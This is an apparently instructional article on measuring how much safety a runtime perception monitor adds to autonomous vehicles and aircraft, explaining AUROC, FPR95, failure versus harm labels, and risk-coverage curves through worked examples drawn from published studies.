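# How to measure the safety that a runtime perception monitor adds

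## What a perception monitor does and what AUROC measures

A runtime perception monitor checks, while a robot or vehicle is operating, whether the machine can rely on the current output of its perception system. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a car 30 metres ahead or a lane bending left. Neural networks now do most of this work. They make mistakes, often with high confidence, and no test programme can cover every scene a machine will meet. The monitor raises an alarm when its score indicates a mistake. The alarm triggers a fallback, a conservative behaviour such as braking, stopping or switching to a simpler controller. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for cars, for taxiing aircraft and for drones that must pick an emergency landing site. Other authors use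 the terms introspection, self-assessment and integrity monitoring for much the same thing.

A monitor is meant to prevent harm, but researchers usually compare monitors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which they compute from recorded data without any vehicle having to brake. A high AUROC is good evidence that a monitor can tell failures from correct output. Estimating how many collisions the monitor would prevent on the road takes several further measurements.

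### One frame, from sensor to brake

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide, act. Suppose a car is driving down a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car's laser scanner (lidar) records a frame. An object detector, the perception model in this case, turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence value. The list contains the van and two cars but not the pedestrian. The planner receives the same list it would have received without the pedestrian, so the car holds its speed. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such a failure silent, because the planner receives no signal that an object is missing.

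The monitor runs alongside the detector and computes a score for the same frame. The more the frame looks like a failure, the higher the score. The software compares the score with a threshold that the engineers fixed beforehand. If the threshold is 0.6 and the score is 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback takes over from the planner, and the car brakes. If the score is 0.5, the car drives on as it would without a monitor.

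A monitor cannot find missed pedestrians by checking the detector's list of objects against the true list, because the true list is not available on the road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that this leaves only indirect signs: disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physics, objects that flicker in and out between frames, or unusual activity inside the network. TRIM uses the last of these. It condenses each channel of the detector's intermediate layers into five statistics (the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and two percentiles). A small second network takes these statistics from the last four frames as input and estimates the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. TRIM does not indicate which road user was missed, or where.

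The available fallbacks are often poor. The simplest is to switch to a controller that does not need the faulty component, but a car that depends on vision rarely has one. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the remaining options are usually to hand control to a human or to brake hard. A human may react too slowly, and a hard stop on a motorway has its own dangers.

Monitors differ in what they look for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three main kinds and build one of each for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is being used in the conditions it was designed for, in this case whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within a normal approach. An unfamiliar-input detector, usually called an out-of-distribution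 (OOD) detector, compares incoming data with the training data, for instance by brightness and colour saturation. A model-error detector checks the network's internal values or output for signs that a prediction is wrong. The inputs that are unfamiliar and the inputs that the network gets wrong overlap only partly, so a monitor's score depends on which of these the testers count as failures.

### Right alarms, false alarms and the ROC curve

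To test a monitor, researchers run it on recorded frames in which human annotators have already marked the true objects. They label each frame as a failure or as correct, then check whether the monitor raised an alarm. An alarm on a failure is a true positive, and an alarm on a correct frame is a false positive. Silence on a failure is a false negative, and silence on a correct frame is a true negative. These terms are easy to confuse with the detector's own positives and negatives. A missed pedestrian is a false negative of the detector and, if the monitor flags the frame, a true positive of the monitor.

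Two rates summarise the outcome at a given threshold. Recall is the share of failures on which the monitor alarms, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct cases on which it alarms:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The letters stand for the counts of true and false positives and negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of correct frames that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false.

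An example with ten frames shows how the rates depend on the threshold. Suppose the detector failed on four frames, which the monitor scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The detector was correct on the other six, which the monitor scored 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score is at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Recall | Correct frames flagged | False-positive rate |
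|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left, where the monitor never alarms, to the top right, where it always does. Each row of the table is one point on the curve. The monitor's operating point is the threshold at which engineers actually run it, together with the resulting recall and false-positive rate.

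### AUROC by counting pairs

AUROC is the area under that curve. The same number has a second meaning that is easier to work with: it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula, in which $S^+$ is the score of a random failure (in the survey's setting, an unfamiliar input) and $S^-$ the score of a random correct case:

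$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Ten frames are few enough to do this by hand. Pairing each of the four failures with each of the six correct frames gives 24 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the failure has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied.

| Score of the failure | Correct frames with a lower score | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
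| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The points add up to 18.5, and dividing by 24 gives an AUROC of about 0.77. The area under the plotted curve has the same value.

A perfect monitor, which scores every failure above every correct frame, has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to score correct frames above failures. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a simple monitor that gives a frame a higher failure score when the detector's highest confidence value is lower, and measured an AUROC of 0.436. Their likely explanation is that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and in a crowded frame the detector nearly always assigns high confidence to at least one object. TRIM reached 0.704 on the same frames, which means it scores a random failed frame above a random correct one about 70% of the time.

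Many papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. In the ten-frame example, reaching 95% recall requires catching all four failures. Only the threshold of 0.3 does that, so FPR95 is 67%. For TRIM it is 75.9%. A car that used TRIM to catch 95% of the frames with missed objects would also raise an alarm on about three quarters of the frames with no missed objects, so Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as one signal among several and not to raise alarms alone.

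Anyone who compares FPR95 values has to check which class each paper treats as positive, because work on unfamiliar inputs often reverses the definition. *AOE* (2026), which presents a method for OOD detection, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, and defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. If failures take the place of unfamiliar inputs in the ten-frame example, the monitor must accept all six correct frames. The threshold must then lie above 0.7, which leaves two of the four failures unflagged and gives an FPR95 of 50% instead of 67%. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the two classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

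### Why researchers report it

AUROC's main attraction is that it needs no threshold. A laboratory that develops a monitor seldom knows how much harm a false alarm will do the eventual user, and a comparison at one arbitrary threshold can favor either monitor. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a monitor for missed objects in camera images, which ranked first by AUROC in all four combinations of detector and dataset tested. In one combination, LFA scored 0.912 and a simpler monitor 0.891, but at the thresholds used, LFA missed 21% of the frames with errors and the simpler monitor missed only 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the scarcity of error frames in that test and consider AUROC the better guide to how well the scores separate frames with errors from those without. Their reading is fair, since another threshold might have suited LFA better. But a monitor in a car must run at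 a single threshold, which AUROC does not provide.

AUROC also does not depend on how common failures are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that watch learned controllers, gives this as a difference from measures built on precision (the share of alarms that are right). If the example had a thousand copies of each of the six correct frames, there would be 24,000 pairs and 18,500 points, so the AUROC would still be 0.77. At the threshold of 0.6, the monitor would still raise three right alarms, but it would raise 2,000 false ones instead of two. This stability is convenient for researchers. In the test data for TRIM, 15% of the frames contain a miss, far more than anyone would accept in a car on the road, and the AUROC needs no correction for that.

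These two properties let researchers compare monitors within a paper and, with more caution, across papers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) used AUROC to test whether reading a driving network's internal values improves a monitor. A monitor that read those values predicted large errors in the planned path with an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924 on the same labels, and adding the internal values brought no measurable improvement. The comparison is sound because only the monitor's input changed. Definitions of failure often differ between papers, which also affects AUROC. Yatbaz and colleagues saw AUROC rise when their only change was to shorten the distance within which a detection counts as a match.

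AUROC is still the usual headline metric. It is the "primary ranking metric" for TRIM and the first result in the abstract of the audit by Advani and colleagues. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard metric for OOD detection, and *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, uses it as the primary metric. In robotics, the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) finds that studies of failure detection frequently report it. The evaluation of *EvoEye* (2026), a monitor tested on the open-source driving system Apollo, includes AUROC among other measures to show how well the monitor's scores discriminate across all thresholds.

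### An example vehicle

A hypothetical vehicle, with invented numbers, can illustrate the measurements that AUROC does not provide. The vehicle averages 30 mph. Its perception system processes 10 frames a second, so the vehicle moves about 4.4 feet between frames, and the monitor scores every frame. The monitor has an AUROC of 0.999. At its operating point, it catches 90% of hazardous failures, meaning perception errors that would lead to harm if the system kept acting on them, and its false-positive rate is 0.1% per frame. Hazardous failures occur once per 1,000 hours of driving.

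The example vehicle's monitor has a deliberately high AUROC, so poor ranking of frames will not be the cause of any difficulties the vehicle runs into. Published values that high come from easy tests. *OOD-RL-Bench* reports about 0.999 for one detector when the disturbance is plain random noise, while another detector averages 0.539 across the benchmark.

Even so, an AUROC of 0.999 leaves out four things. It does not determine the operating point, since monitors with this AUROC can catch anything from almost none to almost all failures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, depending on the shape of the curve. The rarity of failures does not affect it, so it would still be 0.999 if hazardous failures came once an hour. Timing does not affect it either, and a failed frame with a high score counts the same whether the vehicle still has room to stop or has already hit the pedestrian. It also does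 not measure the effect of the fallback, so it is the same for a vehicle that pulls over smoothly after an alarm and one that brakes into the path of a lorry.

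## Decide which failures the monitor must catch

A monitor's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC all depend on what the testers count as a failure. They can label a frame as one for three different reasons:

- the input is unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution label);
- the perception output differs from the truth by more than a set tolerance (an error label);
- acting on the output would lead to harm in this situation (a harm label).

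Suppose the example vehicle drives down a street on a clear afternoon, and the testers pick four frames. They accept any box within two metres of the true object as correct.

| What happens in the frame | Unfamiliar? | Error? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a dinosaur costume waits at a bus stop, and the detector correctly reports a pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| The detector misses a car parked in a driveway | No | Yes | No |
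| The detector misses a cyclist ahead in the vehicle's lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| The detector places a stopped car 1.5 metres too far away, and the planner aims to stop one metre behind it | No | No | Yes |

A monitor that alarms only on the costume has a recall of 100% for out-of-distribution inputs and 0% for both errors and harm. One that alarms only on the parked car and the cyclist has a recall of 0% for out-of-distribution inputs, 100% for errors and 50% for harm.

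### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution labels take the least work to make because nobody has to check the network's answers. Researchers label held-out images from the network's own dataset as familiar and images from another source as unfamiliar. This works as a safety test only if networks are right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why both assumptions fail, and later work on monitors, including that of Dario and colleagues, builds on its argument.

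They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error monitor flags every input $x$ for which the network's answer $f(x)$ differs from the true answer $\Omega(x)$. If engineers retrain the network, the error labels change, whereas out-of-distribution labels depend only on the task and the training data.

It is also hard to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. If a tester treats every image at factor two as unfamiliar, and therefore as a failure, the network will have classified about four in five of those images correctly.

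Their main experiment measured how useful a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would be. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes of object, three with altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing two network architectures on the resulting 27 out-of-distribution datasets gave 54 test cases. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flags exactly those. Its AUROC for unfamiliar inputs is 1 by construction.

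They then scored the same detector on how many of the network's errors it caught. It should do best on new classes, because a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. Yet its median recall on new classes was below 93%, so in at least half of those cases it missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, where many of its alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

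The 93% also depends on how many unfamiliar images the testers include. At 93.7% accuracy, a network makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the testers add 10,000 images of new classes, the network gets them all wrong, and the flawless detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If they add only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. A car on its usual roads probably meets few new classes of object, so the lower figure is more relevant.

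Monitor rankings did not carry over reliably from one kind of label to the other either. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 cases, once with each kind of label. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that flags network activations beyond the range seen in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar inputs. A team that chose its monitor from an out-of-distribution benchmark could easily choose the wrong one. The experiments used small photographs and simple classification, so these particular rankings may not apply to a car.

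Many out-of-distribution detectors do not measure unfamiliarity well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that detectors built on a trained classifier measure the classifier's uncertainty, or how far its internal features lie from those seen in training. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used a common feature-based detector to flag dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. A score that follows the network's uncertainty may still detect errors well, but testers need error labels to check this.

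### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors against the same error labels, so the approaches can be compared. The test set held 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of their combined area. By this measure the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below are calculated from the shares they report.

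| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If a monitor flagged images at random, about 20% of its alarms would be correct. Alarms from the operating-conditions and unfamiliar-input monitors were correct only slightly more often, so on these images they gave almost no information about errors. The model-error monitor caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half as many false alarms. Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the good images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

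The ranking reversed when they corrupted the images with blur, noise, fog or extra brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor flagged every image, so it caught every error, while the model-error monitor caught only 6% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the two monitors complement each other, and recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first, then using the model-error monitor on the rest.

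That is sensible, but a high recall on corrupted images can mislead. In medium fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor flagged 76% of the images the network got wrong and 79% of those it got right, because it was detecting the fog. A tester who used only foggy images and looked only at recall would have concluded that the monitor was good at detecting errors.

### Two ways to label harm

Most perception errors do no harm. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) put perception faults into 100 simulated driving scenarios, and only 24 of the scenarios ended in a collision. A monitor scored on whether it detects errors would get full credit for raising an alarm in all 100, but a car that braked at every alarm would brake 76 times with no collision to prevent. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*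 (2020) had already judged perception by its consequences, using a score based on how much detections influence the planner. Human judges agreed with this score significantly more often than with the usual detection metrics.

One way to obtain harm labels is to compute every state from which the vehicle comes to harm. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) does this for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator, where harm means leaving the runway. A network takes the image from a wing camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft towards the centreline as it moves at a constant 5 metres per second.

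Gupta and colleagues laid a grid over the possible states, with 101 sideways positions, 101 positions along the runway and 101 headings, or about a million combinations. At each grid point they rendered the camera image, ran it through the network and the controller, and recorded the steering command. These commands determine where the aircraft goes from any starting state. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the runway edge, counted as negative outside the runway, and let $\zeta_x(\tau)$ be the aircraft's state $\tau$ seconds after it starts from $x$. The value of a state is the smallest margin over the next eight seconds:

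$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 8} l(\zeta_x(\tau))$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the aircraft reaches or crosses the edge of the runway, and the image seen from $x$ gets a harm label. Control engineers call the set of such states a backward reachable tube.

Lighting changes the image and therefore the steering, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the computation for every combination of three runways, morning or night, and clear or overcast skies, 12 conditions in all. They drew 20,000 random states from each condition, which gave 240,000 images without manual labelling, and trained a classifier on them to serve as the monitor. They tested it at a new time of day on the same three runways and at two new airports. Recall was between 90% and 97%. They also report accuracy but no false-positive rate, so the results do not show how often the monitor would interrupt a safe taxi run.

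They also compared these labels with error labels, and the two disagreed. Depending on the starting state, the aircraft could stay on the runway despite a large error in the network's estimate, or leave it after a small one. Changing the error threshold for failure did not remove the mismatch. The monitor's mistakes clustered at the edge of the unsafe set, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels. An aircraft that starts just inside the set may only just leave the runway, so it makes sense to report these borderline cases separately.

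The grid works because the taxiing aircraft has only three state variables. A city street has far too many, so the practical way to get harm labels there is to put faults into simulated drives and record which drives end in harm. Antonante and colleagues did this in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. Their faults were 35 missed obstacles, 30 ghost obstacles, 30 wrong estimates (of another vehicle's speed, size or orientation, or of a traffic light) and five errors in the car's own position. They gave a scenario a harm label if it ended in a collision.

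A monitor on the road has to predict such labels before the collision happens. For this purpose Antonante and colleagues define relative scenario risk, which measures how much danger a perception failure adds. The calculation starts when a fault detector finds an inconsistency, for example a car that the radar picked up and the camera missed. Software then builds a plausible scene that includes the missing car. A prediction model samples 1,000 possible futures for the scene as perceived and 1,000 for the plausible scene, with the vehicle following its current plan in both. Each future gets a cost, which is higher the closer the vehicle comes to a collision. If $A$ is the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the plausible scene, the relative scenario risk is

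$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

This risk is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous given that the perceived scene looks acceptable. The cost threshold $\theta$ adapts to the traffic. In the best-performing version, it was the 99th percentile of the costs in the perceived scene, so a busy junction has a higher threshold than an empty road. A missed car in a driveway hardly changes the costs, so the risk stays low, but a missed car in the vehicle's own lane pushes most of the plausible costs above the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm if the risk exceeds 0.9 with at least 90% confidence.

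This monitor alarmed in 22 of the 24 scenarios that ended in a collision, a recall of 92%, and in five of the other 76. A more pessimistic baseline, which assumes that other road users may steer towards a collision, caught 23 of the collisions but alarmed in about 94 of the 100 scenarios. The result is limited because the plausible scenes in the experiment were the true scenes with a little random noise, so the monitor had almost exact information about what perception had got wrong. Harm labels also leave few positive cases, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 74% to 98%.

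### The objection that harm labels depend on the planner

Gupta and colleagues' labels hold for one controller at one speed in one simulator. Antonante and colleagues used a single planner, and their simulated pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths without reacting to the car. Another planner might avoid some of the 24 collisions and cause new ones, which would change the same monitor's recall.

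A short calculation shows how much speed alone can matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it, which requires no planner. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

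where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t_r$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose the example vehicle's detector misses a stopped car 25 metres ahead. At 30 mph the vehicle would have to brake at 4.3 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. At 20 mph it would need only 1.8 m/s², which they class as safe. The detector's mistake is identical in both cases.

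Kaul and colleagues applied their ratings to three perception systems on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The ratings are easy to compute but rough. The check for possible collisions ignores lanes, and on one dataset about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. They recommend the method for choosing which errors to examine more closely, and say that it cannot replace closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it perceives next.

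Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) also warn against relying exclusively on planner-centred metrics, based on experiments in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They ran 16 object detectors inside a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and checked which offline scores predicted how well the car drove.

The reply to the objection is that safety is a property of the whole system. How dangerous a missed cyclist is depends on the vehicle's direction and speed. Error labels leave this dependence out, but it still exists, and even setting a two-metre tolerance requires an assumption about how much inaccuracy a planner can handle. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about monitors, which they think should operate at every level from the raw data to the complete system.

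The reply is convincing for the safety assessment of a particular vehicle, which has a particular planner and a known range of speeds. The objection is stronger for a laboratory that compares monitors without knowing who will use them. Error labels are the better choice for such a laboratory, and they also remain valid when engineers update the planner.

### Choosing labels and checking the test set

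An evaluator who wants to know how much safety a monitor adds can proceed as follows.

1. Define the harm in physical terms and with a time limit, such as "the vehicle hits a road user within eight seconds". Two testers should reach the same label independently.
2. Run every scenario with perfect perception first. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a test in CARLA: all 54 scenarios ended safely with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the learned perception system. Those 45 can be put down to perception. If a scenario ends badly even with perfect perception, it does not belong among the failures that a perception monitor should catch.
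3. Give every case all three labels and score each alarm against each of them. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, did this with two. In their scheme, an alarm on a familiar image that the network got wrong is a false positive for unfamiliar inputs and a true positive for errors. Recall on the harm labels should be the main result.
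4. Decide in advance how to count alarms on harmless errors. With harm labels they are false positives, because the vehicle brakes without need, even though the perception output really was wrong. A separate false-positive rate for error-free frames shows how many of the false alarms are of this kind.
5. Record the planner, the speed range and the simulator version next to the results, and label the cases again when any of these changes.

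The test set may also contain too few ordinary errors, meaning errors on inputs that resemble the training data. The flawless detector from Guérin and colleagues' experiment provides a quick check, because its recall on any test set equals the share of errors that fall on unfamiliar inputs. If 480 of 500 errors come from foggy frames and fog is the only unfamiliar condition, a perfect fog detector catches 96% of the errors, and the test cannot distinguish it from a good error monitor. Adding failures from ordinary drives fixes this. The set should also include unfamiliar scenes that the perception system handles correctly, because a monitor that reacts to novelty will raise its false alarms there.

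Near-duplicate images are another risk. Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in either the training data or the validation data, because pictures of one runway are too similar to count as independent. Frames from one street need the same treatment.

Finally, the evaluator should report recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and weight each figure by how often failures of that kind occur in operation. The example vehicle's 90% recall is meant to apply to hazardous failures on the road, but a much weaker monitor could score 90% on a test set with the wrong mix of inputs. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of hazardous failures on unfamiliar inputs and 58% of those on familiar ones. If 80% of the hazardous failures in the test set are on unfamiliar inputs, its measured recall is 90%. If only 20% of those on the road are, its recall on the road is 66%.

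## Choose a threshold with risk-coverage curves

Once the labels are settled, the evaluator can choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The example vehicle's monitor scores ten frames a second, so even a modest false-positive rate would make the vehicle brake repeatedly for no reason. Such a vehicle can use only the far left of the ROC curve, where false positives are rare, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still have low recall there.

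### Recall at low false-positive rates

A simple model shows how far recall can drop. Suppose the monitor's scores for correct frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for failures follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random failure's score and a random correct frame's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

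$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A threshold of $t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ holds the false-positive rate at $\alpha$ and gives a recall of $\Phi(d - t)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

An AUROC of 0.95 requires $d = 1.645 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.33$. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, which is also the average failure score, so recall is 50%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the threshold to 3.09 and reduces recall to $\Phi(-0.76)$, or 22%. Catching 90% of failures at a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires $d = 3.09 + 1.28 = 4.37$, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. The example vehicle's monitor has these values.

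| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

Real scores seldom follow two normal curves of equal width. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 62% of failures at a false-positive rate of 0.1% if the failure scores spread twice as widely as the correct ones, but only 0.6% if they spread half as widely. The table is therefore a rough guide, and the evaluator has to measure recall at the intended false-positive rate.

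A classifier can have higher overall accuracy than another and still catch fewer unsafe cases at a low false-positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested language models that flag unsafe text. Letting a model write out its reasoning first improved overall accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one classifier's average recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The reasoning pushed scores towards the extremes, so the model gave many wrong answers with as much confidence as right ones. On one test set, the classifier with reasoning caught 89% of unsafe texts at its default threshold but also flagged 44% of safe ones, and it caught none at a false-positive rate of 1%.

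AUROC can also undervalue a monitor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its collision monitor with a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths of other road users. The rule is precise when there is an overlap, but it cannot rank the remaining cases, which are the large majority. This greatly lowers its AUROC, although the rule might still work well in a car that can raise only very few alarms.

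One remedy is the partial AUROC, which takes the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing the area by that rate gives the average recall over the range. For the normal-curve monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 and a limit of 1%, the average is just under 40%. This average is best reported with the recall at the limit. FPR95, which *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists among the metrics for 3D perception, does not help here because it describes a point far from the left end of the curve, at a false-positive rate of 25% for the same monitor.

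Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, raise the different objection that AUROC does not indicate how hard it is to find a good threshold. An AUROC of 1 means only that at least one threshold perfectly separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If familiar inputs score near 0 and unfamiliar ones near 1, almost any threshold works. If the two groups' scores nearly touch, a small mistake in the threshold causes many misses or many false alarms, yet AUROC is 1 in both cases.

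The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. The tester plots the false-positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves, so lower values are better. The paper that proposes AUTC acknowledges two weaknesses. AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it changes when someone stretches or squeezes the scores, even though a matching change of threshold would leave every alarm the same. AUTC helps check how much room for error a threshold has, but the paper recommends reporting a result at a fixed threshold with it.

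According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), neither AUROC nor FPR95 can measure whether an object detector ignores the unfamiliar objects in a scene. If a monitor scores only the boxes that the detector draws, both metrics leave out any object without a box. Labelling whole frames, as in the earlier examples, avoids this.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the alarms. An evaluator also needs to know how often the vehicle will use its perception output and how good that output will be. For $n$ frames, let $a_i$ be 1 if the monitor lets frame $i$ through and 0 if it rejects it by raising an alarm. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on that frame, for now 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output. Three quantities follow:

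$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$$

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i a_i$$

Selective risk is the average loss among the outputs that the monitor lets through. Generalized risk is the total loss on those outputs divided by the number of all frames, including the rejected ones, so it equals coverage times selective risk. The term comes from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024).

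Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames and the perception system fails on 50 of them. The monitor rejects 100 frames, 40 of which are failures. Coverage is 900/1,000, or 0.90. Ten of the 900 accepted frames are failures, so selective risk is 10/900, or 1.11%. Generalized risk is 10/1,000, or 1.0%. Without the monitor, both risks would be 5%.

These quantities follow from recall and the false-positive rate once the share of failures, $p$, is known:

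$$\text{generalized risk} = p\,(1-\text{recall})$$

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - p\cdot\text{recall} - (1-p)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}$$

In the example, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 60/950, or 6.3%. Failures are usually far more common in test sets than on the road, so the risks measured on test sets are too high for the road. If only 0.1% of frames on the road are failures and the two rates stay the same, coverage rises to 0.94 and generalized risk drops to 0.02%. The evaluator should make this correction before comparing a measured risk with a safety requirement.

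### How to draw the curve and read it

A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every possible threshold. To draw one, you sort the frames by monitor score, starting with the lowest, which indicates the most trustworthy frame. You then let the frames through one at a time, recomputing coverage and risk after each addition. Frames with tied scores go through together, because no threshold can separate them.

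Four of the ten frames in the earlier ROC example were failures, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The ten frames give the following points.

| Highest score let through | Coverage | Failures let through | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
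| 0.6 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

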